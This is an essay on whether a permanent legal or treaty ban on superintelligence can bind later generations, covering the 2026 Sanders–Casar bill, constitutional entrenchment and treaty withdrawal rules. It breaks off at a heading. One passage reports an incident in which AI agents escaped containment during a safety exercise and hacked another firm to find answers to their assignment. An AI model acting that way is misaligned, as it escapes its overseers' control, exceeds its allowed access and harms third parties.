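# May the present generation permanently ban superintelligence for its successors?

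## What a permanent ban on superintelligence would be

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Nobody has built it. In September 2026, two members of the United States Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced a bill to ban it permanently. Other campaigners want a ban that would last until certain conditions are met. Either kind of ban would apply to people who are now children or not yet born, who have no vote on it but would live with the harms and benefits.

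Whether the living have the right to make such a rule is a question of legitimacy, which is the right to make a rule that others have reason to accept as binding. This is separate from whether the rule is wise. A parliament can pass a foolish tax law that citizens still have reason to obey. A foreign power that secretly sabotaged every advanced chip factory might prevent a catastrophe without having any right to decide for everyone else. So even a very good argument that superintelligence is dangerous does not by itself show that the present generation may forbid it to all later ones. The danger still matters to legitimacy, because any claim to bind later people will depend heavily on how bad the alternative is.

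### Why some want a ban and others reject it

Supporters mainly fear that humans would lose control of a superintelligence. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Sanders also points to a recent incident in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. Opponents answer that if the United States stops, China will carry on. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to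 Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some people who take the danger seriously also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for pressing Congress to act but asked for "a more measured approach". Even if everybody obeyed it, a ban would give up whatever a safe superintelligence could have done for medicine or science.

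Supporters of a ban disagree about whether their reason for it would ever run out, which affects how long it should last. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, backs a prohibition but talks about what researchers must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he sees the obstacle as one that science might remove. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the same statement, thinks that superintelligence would by definition be beyond human understanding and control. If he is right, no amount of research would help, and the reason for a ban will be as good in three hundred years as it is today. Scholz supports a ban "for the foreseeable future", which is not forever. In a speech reported in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders concedes that the experts' fears may turn out to be misplaced but argues for acting anyway.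 His argument supports a ban for as long as the uncertainty lasts. To support a permanent ban, it needs a further premise, such as that the uncertainty will never lift or that nobody could trust a later decision to go ahead.

### Five grades of permanence

People use "permanent" loosely in this debate. It helps to sort bans by what it would take to end them.

1. A pause with an end date lapses on a day that its makers choose in advance, unless somebody renews it. There seems to be no pure example for superintelligence. The nearest is the open letter of 2023 in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes it. Six months was the minimum, and a minimum is not an end date.
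2. A conditional prohibition stays in force until stated conditions hold. Sanders introduced one in March 2026, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers "until legislation is enacted" that protects the public from the dangers of AI.
3. An indefinite revisable ban has no end date, but a later democratic process can change it or lift it. Most criminal law is of this kind. Nobody expects the law against fraud to expire, and any legislature could amend it next year.
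4. An entrenched ban is harder to change than ordinary law. Switzerland has one on another technology: its constitution forbids human cloning, and to alter the constitution the Swiss need a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in most of the cantons as well.
5. An irrevocable ban is one that no later process may lawfully lift, or that later people could not in practice undo. Germany's constitution has an eternity clause, a provision that puts certain principles, human dignity and democracy among them, beyond any amendment. No country appears to protect a ban on a technology in this way.

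These grades overlap, especially around the conditional prohibition, whose effect depends largely on who decides that the condition holds. Under the data center bill the condition is a new law, so Congress could end the moratorium whenever it had the votes to pass one. That is very close to an indefinite revisable ban. But a condition that nobody can ever satisfy makes a prohibition permanent in effect, whatever its drafters intended.

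### Legal and physical permanence

The definition of an irrevocable ban combines legal and physical permanence, but a ban can have one without the other. A ban is legally permanent if there is no lawful way to lift it. It is physically permanent if the means of building superintelligence are gone: the specialized chips, the factories that make them, or the knowledge of how to design and train the systems.

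A ban on superintelligence can be hard for later generations to undo because of the law, because of practical obstacles, or both. Suppose that a government bans superintelligence by ordinary statute and dismantles every advanced chip factory to enforce the ban. A later majority can repeal the statute quickly, but it may then need decades before it can build superintelligence. Now suppose that another government puts the ban in an eternity clause, a constitutional provision that cannot lawfully be repealed, and leaves the factories running. Its successors could build superintelligence quite soon, but only by breaking the law or replacing the constitution.

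Physical permanence also comes in degrees. A country that destroys its chips can buy or make more. Factories take years to replace and need a trained workforce. Knowledge is the hardest to remove, because it is in published papers and many people's heads, and it is difficult to see how a government could deliberately erase it. It can still fade if nobody practises the craft for two or three generations. A ban might therefore become harder to reverse the longer it lasts, even if its legal status never changed. It could also become easier to reverse, because ordinary progress in computing, which a ban on superintelligence need not stop, might make superintelligence cheaper and easier to build every decade.

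### The proposals now on the table

The best-known proposal is a statement that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, issued in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the statement, whose signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It would stay in force until scientists had reached a broad consensus that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

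This is a conditional prohibition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent signatory, denies that it is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, because the text assumes that the prohibition could one day be lifted. But it sets no date and doesn't say who would certify the consensus or measure the buy-in, so the prohibition could last for a very long time. A draft of the data center bill already quotes the wording (Senate Legislative Counsel, 2026).

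Two other proposals from campaigners also stop short of a permanent ban. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Member states would limit the computing power used to train AI, gather AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict some kinds of research. The word "premature" implies that there could be a right time, and the draft includes terms on which a state may withdraw. It relies more on physical controls than the FLI statement does, but a later decision could release the monitored chips. The restrictions on research come nearer to physical permanence, because they would slow the growth of the knowledge that a later generation would need. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive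 director, argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* for legal caps on the computation used to train and run AI systems, so that companies build controllable tools rather than autonomous general intelligence. Later legislators could raise or lower those caps.

Sanders and Casar go further than any of these, at least in their announcement of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, proposes both a permanent ban on developing and deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later.

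The ban's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence, and the sponsors narrowed that definition before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill as introduced covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Read literally, a permanent ban with the earlier wording could deny this and every later generation an AI that is only as good as a competent person at a wide range of office work.

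Even the narrower wording bans more than what is usually called superintelligence. It covers any system that exceeds human performance in most domains, whereas the usual definition requires a system to exceed it greatly. The bill also has a second, independent test, which a system meets if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could in principle meet that test while being mediocre at nearly everything else. Few people would want to leave such a system to their grandchildren, so the second test is probably easier to defend as permanent. The first test concerns only ability, so it would forbid a system far cleverer than any human even if everyone had come to agree that it was harmless.

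The bill would prohibit acquiring or distributing superintelligence as well as developing and deploying it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also ban systems with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, as Roll Call reports, include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce these bans and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that had been built. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorization to operate. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, using export controls among other tools.

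The pause, by contrast, is a conditional prohibition, and the government controls the condition. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. The Standard reports that, during the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model), or deploy those they had not yet released. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, so a president who disliked the department and declined to staff it would prolong the pause. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

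The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence has no such built-in condition in the sponsors' one-page summary. It may be permanent in politics, but in law it would be an ordinary statute, and Landes concludes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that a later Congress could reverse it by legislating again. On the scale above, it is an indefinite revisable ban, two grades below an irrevocable one. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's position is that developers should gradually raise the limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve. This differs from the ban in who must act for things to change, since under the ban superintelligence stays illegal until a majority decides otherwise.

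Two features of the bill could nonetheless push the ban up the scale. First, the bill seeks international agreements, and a treaty gives other governments a stake in the rule and can make it harder for a single legislature to drop. Second, it restricts precursors, the systems that lead up to superintelligence. If a system were only destroyed, engineers could build another from the chips and textbooks that remained, but a ban on precursors would also keep anyone from learning how to build superintelligence, and perhaps from learning how to build it safely. A Congress considering whether to lift the ban after fifty years might have the legal power to do so but very little evidence on which to decide.

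### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders intends to do so when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar.

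He may find the new Congress friendlier. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original backers of the House bill, wants the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda on the first day. But a Democratic majority does not guarantee a majority for this bill. Landes also notes that voters approved restrictions in about 33 of some 45 local ballot measures on data centers, and that they were worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Given those motives, the results are weak evidence that the public wants to ban superintelligence.

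The White House is the larger obstacle. Trump has denounced what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. His administration prefers voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes an order he signed in June 2026 that created a process for developers to voluntarily share models with the government before release. Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto, so a ban is unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind.

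Legislators who favor a ban can therefore still choose what kind. They could seek a conditional prohibition like FLI's, an ordinary statute like the Sanders–Casar bill, or a rule that their successors would find hard to repeal. Which of these degrees of permanence, if any, may the present generation impose on later ones?

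## How constitutions and statutes bind later legislatures

Lawmakers who want a ban to outlast them can put it in an ordinary statute, in a constitution, or in an eternity clause, a part of the constitution that nobody may amend. A statute binds citizens, companies and officials, but the next legislature can repeal it. A constitutional ban binds legislatures as well, and its opponents need an unusually large or long-lasting majority to remove it. An eternity clause bars even that majority from removing the ban, at least formally.

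### Ordinary statutes

Under an old rule of English and American law, one legislature cannot bind the next. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, argued that Parliament is sovereign and so has no superior. If an earlier Parliament could pass laws that a later one had no power to repeal, the earlier one would be superior to the later one. When two statutes conflict, courts therefore apply the later one.

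Calling a statute permanent does not stop a later legislature from repealing it. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule 2002) describes an Ohio law that "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County. In 1879 the Supreme Court held that the law could not bind later legislatures. The Sanders–Casar ban is "permanent" only in the same sense. In their summary, Sanders and Casar list no bar on repeal and no special majority for it, so an ordinary repeal would lift the ban. If a president who favored the ban vetoed the repeal, 34 senators could keep the ban in force by voting against an override, as they could with any statute.

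The American law professors Posner and Vermeule want to discard the rule and let legislatures entrench statutes. They imagine a law that bans bicycles in the park and requires a two-thirds vote for its repeal. A later majority could get round this by repealing the two-thirds requirement before the ban, so the law must also require a two-thirds vote to repeal the requirement itself. They argue that Blackstone's appeal to equality does not rule out such a law, because legislatures that may all bind their successors also have equal powers.

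Their best argument is a comparison between the bicycle law and a decision to replace the park's smooth paths with gravel. Both keep bicycles out after the majority has changed its mind. Nobody doubts that a legislature may lay gravel, so they argue that it may also set a voting rule. The comparison fits superintelligence well, since dismantling the chip factories would also put a physical obstacle in the way of a later majority. But a later majority that wants smooth paths can have them if it pays for the work, whereas under the two-thirds rule a minority of just over a third can block repeal however much the majority is willing to spend.

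Sterk (2003) objects that Posner and Vermeule leave open whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute, so it is unclear in what sense the statute would be binding. He also fears that special interests would abuse the power to entrench, to the detriment of later generations. American law still follows the traditional rule against entrenched statutes.

A statute can nonetheless become hard to repeal without any formal protection. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines the theory of legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn that this happens to some statutes because of the social movements behind them and the agencies that carry them out. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a department, which after twenty years would have a budget, as well as staff and allies in Congress with reasons to defend the ban.

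Formal entrenchment can also last a long time before it fails. Britain's laws of union with Scotland (1706) and Ireland (1800) contained terms that Parliament meant to put beyond repeal. Later Parliaments overrode some of these terms in the nineteenth century, but Posner and Vermeule point out that by then the terms had lasted longer than many constitutions.

### Supermajorities and second votes

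A ban in the United States Constitution would be much harder to remove. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to propose a repeal, and three-quarters of the states would have to ratify it. Thirteen states could therefore block repeal, and the thirteen least populous have less than 5 percent of the country's population.

Other countries rely more on delay. The Danish parliament must pass an amendment, face an election and then pass the same text again. The amendment then goes to a referendum, where it needs the support of a majority of those voting and at least 40 percent of the whole electorate. The Netherlands also requires an election between two parliamentary votes, and a two-thirds majority at the second.

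Requiring a delay before a ban on superintelligence could be repealed might be more useful than requiring a large majority. A government that feared losing a race might want to lift the ban within weeks, and a delay that included an election would give the public time to learn whether the danger had changed. A settled majority would still get its way eventually, whereas under a supermajority rule it might never do so. Gilbert (2019) explains in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* that this risk comes with the stability such rules bring.

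Even a demanding supermajority rule does not prevent repeal when opinion changes enough. In 1919 the United States ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks. Bryant (2003) notes in *Stopping Time* that several prominent supporters of repeal, including the lawyer Clarence Darrow, at first thought it was a constitutional impossibility, but the country repealed the amendment in 1933.

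### Eternity clauses

Most of Germany's Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, can be amended by a two-thirds vote in each legislative chamber. Article 79(3), known as the eternity clause, forbids amendments that would affect principles such as human dignity and democracy, the division of the country into states, or the states' part in making federal law. The drafters had watched the Weimar Republic give way to a dictatorship. Yet under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect, though lawyers dispute whether the new constitution could abandon the protected principles.

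The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 742 national constitutions from 1789 to 2015 and found that 212 of them, about 28 percent, had at some time contained an unamendable provision. Drafters used such provisions more often after the Second World War. Courts in India, Colombia and several other countries have held that some principles cannot be amended even where the constitution has no such provision.

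Most people would welcome this protection for human dignity, but drafters can also give it to policies, which hold up less well over time. American legislators once came close to protecting slavery this way, and Honduras did protect a limit on presidential terms.

### The Corwin Amendment

In the winter of 1860–61, as Southern states were leaving the Union, Congress sought a concession that might hold the country together. Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment that would prevent any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish or interfere with slavery in a state. The National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020) reports that the House approved it by 133 votes to 65, and the Senate by 24 to 12, exactly the two-thirds it needed. *The Other Thirteenth Amendment(s)*, from the Cleveland Civil War Roundtable, quotes Abraham Lincoln, the incoming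 president, as having no objection to making the protection "express and irrevocable". He sent the text to the states.

Senators disagreed about whether the amendment would work. Stephen Douglas of Illinois thought only the unanimous consent of the states could undo it. He pointed out that the Constitution already barred any amendment from taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. James Mason of Virginia answered that "the power which makes a Constitution can unmake it", and thought this applied to the equal-vote rule too. George Pugh of Ohio objected that the amendment, as drafted, protected slavery but did not protect itself from repeal. A later generation could have repealed it and then abolished slavery, as with the bicycle law. James Simmons of Rhode Island thought the states would simply keep a promise they had made so solemnly.

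Bryant concludes that a later amendment could have repealed the Corwin Amendment. He argues that the framers of 1787 could set limits on amendment that the ordinary amending procedure cannot, because they were acting outside the existing law to found a new order. If he is right, supporters of a truly unamendable ban on superintelligence could not add it to the American Constitution and would have to write a new constitution.

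The Corwin Amendment was never tested. A few states ratified it (the count is disputed), war followed, and in December 1865 the country adopted a Thirteenth Amendment that abolished slavery. We can't infer anything about the motives for a superintelligence ban from this comparison, because the ban that some now want is meant to protect people, whereas Corwin's amendment would have kept about four million people enslaved. But the episode shows that lawmakers' confidence in a permanent rule can be misplaced. Two-thirds of both houses voted to make this one permanent, and within five years, after a civil war, the country had done the opposite.

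### Honduras and the single term

The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one four-year term, and Article 374 prohibited amending this limit. Under other provisions, anyone who promoted re-election could lose their citizenship and spend five to ten years in prison (Marsteintredet 2015, *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*).

In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras defied court orders and pressed ahead with a non-binding vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents saw this as an attempt to end the presidential term limit. Soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica, and Congress declared that he had lost his office by violating the limit. Landau, who had been a consultant to the country's truth commission, concludes in *Honduras* (2015) that Zelaya, the army and Congress had all broken the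 constitution.

Six years later, the political forces that had ousted Zelaya in the name of the presidential term limit got rid of it, as Landau and Sheppard (2015) observe in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*. In 2012 Congress had removed four of the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, with no clear power to do so. In April 2015 the new chamber ruled on suits by a former president and a group of legislators from the governing National Party, and set aside both the term limit and the part of Article 374 that protected it. All five judges voted in favor, but one changed his vote later that day, according to Fox News' *Almost 6 years after coup, Honduras high court voids ban*.

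The Honduran judges held that the presidential term limit conflicted with free speech and with the rights to vote and to run for office. They added that the limit had once been good for democracy, but the country had since become stable enough to do without it. Landau finds this reasoning strikingly weak. Courts elsewhere had struck down amendments that threatened the core of a constitution, but these judges struck down part of the original constitution. President Juan Orlando Hernández then ran for a second term, and in December 2017 ConstitutionNet, a website on constitution-building, reported lethal violence over the contested election.

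Marsteintredet concludes that unamendable clauses are as amendable as any other if judges decide that the conditions behind them have changed. A court could one day rule that a ban on superintelligence made sense in 2026 but that safety research has since made it obsolete, and the court might be right. But in Honduras, the constitution gave voters and legislators no lawful way to decide whether conditions had changed, so the decision was left to five judges, most of whom owed their seats to the party that wanted the change.

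### How long constitutions last

An eternity clause ends with its constitution unless the next one repeats it. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. They estimate that more than half of all constitutions last less than twenty years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at nineteen years. Lifespans vary widely by region. The University of Illinois' *Well constituted constitutions* (2007) gives early figures from the same project, with an average of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America.

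As a rough guide, if constitutions faced the same risk of ending each year and half ended within nineteen years, about one in forty would reach the age of 100 and about one in 1,500 would reach 200. The real risk varies greatly between countries, and the American Constitution has already lasted more than two centuries, so these figures can't predict how long a particular country's constitution will last. Still, constitutions seldom last fifty years, which is a problem for anyone relying on one to keep a ban in place for three hundred.

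A rule can outlive the constitution that contains it. Honduras first made its rules on re-election unamendable in 1957 and carried them over, in a stricter form, into its constitutions of 1965 and 1982. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions with their predecessors on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53, so a new constitution usually keeps much of the old one. A popular ban on superintelligence could also survive several changes of constitution, but only if each new set of drafters chose to keep it.

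Making a constitution harder to amend may shorten its life. Elkins and colleagues find that flexible amendment procedures help constitutions endure, and they reason that people replace a text they cannot adapt. The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, declared the union perpetual and required every state to agree to any amendment. Bryant describes how one proposal after another failed because of that requirement. In 1787 a convention instructed only to revise the Articles wrote a new constitution instead, and decided that nine states could bring it into force.

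Rules about technology are especially likely to become outdated. Elkins and colleagues note that Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to details of the railroads and the telegraph. A definition of superintelligence from the 2020s, with its thresholds for computing power, could look just as quaint in a hundred years.

### For and against unamendable rules

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007) that changing the law is a central activity of democracy, because citizens make mistakes and must be able to correct them. She finds that unamendable laws have often served the strategic interests of the people who made them. She also doubts that such laws prevent change, because when legislators may not revise a rule, judges revise it by interpretation, and voters have much less control over judges. The Honduran case supports both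 of these claims.

In *Constitutional Handcuffs* (2010), the constitutional scholar Richard Albert objects that unamendable provisions take from citizens the power to decide what their constitution should contain, however many of them agree and however long they have thought about it. He accepts that drafters may want to mark some values as fundamental, but thinks they can do so and still leave a lawful, if very difficult, way to amend the provisions that protect them.

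Defenders reply that some unamendable rules protect amendment itself. If a majority abolishes elections, no later majority can amend anything, so a clause that protects elections takes one choice from the present majority and keeps many open for later ones. In the legal form of the argument, which Landau describes as the standard logic behind judicial limits on amendment, the people hold a deeper power to make constitutions, and the limits stop those who only have the power to amend a constitution from usurping that deeper power.

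This is a good reply, but it applies to few rules. It justifies protecting elections, free speech and the amending procedure, because later people need these to change anything else. It would not have justified Corwin's amendment. A ban on superintelligence is a harder case. Banning systems able to disempower humanity, as the Sanders–Casar definition would, comes close to protecting the amending procedure, since people who have lost control of their government cannot amend its constitution. But the definition also covers any system better than humans at most tasks, and the same argument supports banning those only if such a system would itself end self-government.

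### An eternity clause on superintelligence

An unamendable constitutional ban on superintelligence would do more than an ordinary constitutional ban only when agreement on lifting it was wide enough to amend the constitution. Until then, the amendment procedure would protect either ban. The extra protection could be worth having if the majority had panicked or been misled by a company that stood to profit, but it would also block a majority that was well informed and right.

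While the constitution lasted, courts could strike down an attempted repeal. A written rule also helps people resist a government that breaks it. Elkins and colleagues argue that it gives people a shared definition of a violation, and so some assurance that others will resist too. Congress has never proposed an amendment to reduce a state's representation in the Senate, which lends some support to Simmons's point about solemn promises.

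A government could still make the ban ineffective without amending the clause. Posner and Vermeule note that a legislature could get around their bicycle law by declaring that newer two-wheeled machines are not bicycles, or by ordering the park police to concentrate on litter. Likewise, a later legislature could define superintelligence so narrowly that no system ever qualified, or leave the enforcement agency without staff. Judges would have to decide whether each such step was in effect a repeal. They would depend heavily on experts to assess a technical definition, and some of those experts might work for the companies concerned.

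An eternity clause would also have no force abroad. If a superintelligence built in one country could endanger people in all of them, a clause in the American Constitution would leave Americans exposed to whatever China allowed. States have to make treaties to bind each other.

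## How treaties bind later governments

A treaty commits a state rather than the government that signed it. A new government inherits its predecessors' treaties along with their debts, and under international law it cannot use domestic legislation to justify breaking them. A parliament can therefore bind its successors by approving a treaty, which they cannot repeal as they could a statute. The US Congress could still pass a statute that contradicts an earlier treaty, and American courts would apply the statute, but the United States would then be in breach of the treaty and the other parties could respond.

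How long a treaty binds a state depends largely on the rules for leaving it. Most modern treaties have an exit clause, and *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) argues that governments may care as much about its terms as about the rest of the text. Easy exit attracts states that would otherwise stay out and may persuade them to accept stricter duties, but it also gives each state less reason to rely on the others. If the exit rules are strict, fewer states join, and those that do may break the treaty when it becomes too burdensome.

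### The exits in general treaty law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty provides. It also lets the parties end any treaty at any time if all of them consent, so no treaty is irrevocable in law. But unanimous consent may be unattainable, since a single small state could keep a worldwide ban on superintelligence in force by refusing to end it.

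Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give at least 12 months' notice. Drafters who wanted to hold later governments to a ban could therefore leave out the exit clause and make clear that they had done so on purpose, without writing "forever" into the text.

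Under Article 60, if one party to a treaty among many states seriously breaches it, the others can unanimously suspend or end the treaty. A party can also suspend its own obligations without the others' agreement if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a ban on superintelligence would surely be another. If China secretly trained a superintelligence, the United States could lawfully stop observing the ban. Suspension is normally milder than termination, but the difference is small here because a state would need to suspend the ban only once to build something that nobody could undo.

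Articles 61 and 62 cover changes in the world. Under Article 61, a state can leave if something indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared, such as a river whose water two countries had agreed to share. That could hardly apply to a promise not to build superintelligence. Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, looks more useful to a later generation that has learned to build it safely. But it applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

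A treaty that banned superintelligence until it was safe would fail the first of these conditions, because its makers would have foreseen that it might become safe. A treaty that called its ban permanent might leave more room for the argument, because its makers would have assumed that the danger would never end. But a state would still have to show that the change had transformed its duties, and its duty not to build superintelligence would be the same as before. Helfer notes that international law interprets such pleas narrowly.

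### Five treaties compared

States usually write their own rules instead of relying on these defaults. The treaties below all restrict what later governments may do, but they differ widely in how a government can leave.

| Treaty | Duration | How one state can leave | How the parties can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | 25 years at first; indefinite since 1995 | Three months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests | A majority of the parties, including all five recognized nuclear powers |
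| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Unlimited | 90 days' notice, on the same grounds | A majority of the parties, with no vote against |
| Landmine convention (1999) | Unlimited | Six months' notice, with reasons; no exit during an armed conflict | Two-thirds of the parties voting at a conference |
| Antarctic environmental protocol (1998) | No end date | Only after an agreed amendment has stalled | Unanimity among the leading states; a review conference is possible from 2048 |
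| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1976) | No end date | No exit, according to the UN Human Rights Committee | Two-thirds of the parties, but the change binds only those that accept it |

Most countries have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some governments in the 1960s were unwilling to do so permanently, so the treaty called for a conference after 25 years to decide how much longer it should last. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. Governments that had lived under the treaty for a generation thus made the long-term commitment that its negotiators had declined to make for them. But the treaty provided for only one such decision and doesn't require later generations to confirm it.

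Each state judges for itself whether the "supreme interests" clause applies, even though the wording sounds demanding. Helfer finds that such clauses are normal in arms control, while most other treaties don't require a state to give reasons for leaving. North Korea used the clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, though many people believe it ends in 2048. From that year, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any of the states that jointly run the continent may call a review conference. To lift the ban, the conference would need a majority that included three-quarters of the 26 states that were running Antarctica in 1991. All 26 would then have to ratify the change, so any one of them could block it, and binding rules on mining would have to be in force. But if an amendment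 has not taken effect three years after the conference adopts it, any party may give notice and leave two years later. A generation that broadly wants to mine can therefore free itself from a holdout, but this exit is not open to a state that changes its mind alone. This is a more useful model for a ban on superintelligence than the supreme-interests clause, because one defector could endanger everyone.

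The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedoms such as speech and fair trial, comes closest to a treaty that nobody can leave. It has no exit clause, and in 1997 North Korea announced its withdrawal. Later that year, the Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)* concluded that states cannot withdraw. The committee, which monitors the covenant, argued that states had put exit clauses in related texts of the same period, including an optional protocol to the covenant, so they must have left one out of the covenant deliberately. It also argued that the rights belong to the people living in a territory, who keep them when the government changes and even when the state breaks up.

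This second argument would only partly support a ban on superintelligence. People could claim a right to protection from extinction, and a new government should not be able to sign that right away. But the covenant limits what governments may do to people, whereas a ban would also limit what people may study and build. If most people in a country wanted the ban lifted, a government that kept it could not easily claim to be protecting something that belonged to them.

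### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year across all states. He concludes that exits are infrequent but more regular than scholars had assumed. His total covers treaties of every kind, so it is a poor guide to how firmly states would hold to a ban on something they badly wanted.

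States also leave when they have no legal right to withdraw. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization in the years after the Second World War. Helfer observes that these states returned within a few years, as North Korea did to the covenant, and accepted the pretence that they had only paused their participation. For most purposes such an absence does little lasting harm, but a state could use those years to build a superintelligence, and returning afterwards would not undo the damage.

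The recent withdrawals from the landmine convention show how quickly states can abandon a settled commitment. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their exits in December 2025, and with Finland and Poland about to follow, Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called it the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, six months after it notified the United Nations, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Poland's followed on 20 February. The five states had belonged to the convention for about 13 to 22 years, and all cited the military threat from Russia.

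Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, point out that China, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty. The five countries that left it had therefore given up a weapon that their most dangerous neighbor kept, and they wanted it back when they came to fear an invasion. A ban on superintelligence would face the same strain if one capable country stayed outside it. An exit would also do more damage. Landmines remain illegal in most of the world despite the five exits, but a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if a single capable country left and built a superintelligence.

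A country that leaves the mine treaty can rearm relatively easily, because mines are cheap to make. This is true even of Poland, which had dismantled its entire stockpile by 2016, as Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression* recounts. Chip factories are expensive to build, so the physical effects of a superintelligence treaty could outlast its legal force.

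The convention also contains a safeguard that a superintelligence treaty might borrow. A state that is in an armed conflict when its withdrawal notice expires must remain a party until the conflict ends. This affects Ukraine, which is at war and, Sandboxx reports, also set to leave. The older Geneva Conventions, on the treatment of the wounded and of prisoners, have a similar rule. The rule prevents withdrawal when states are most tempted to withdraw, but that same temptation makes a desperate government likely to ignore it.

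### Peremptory norms

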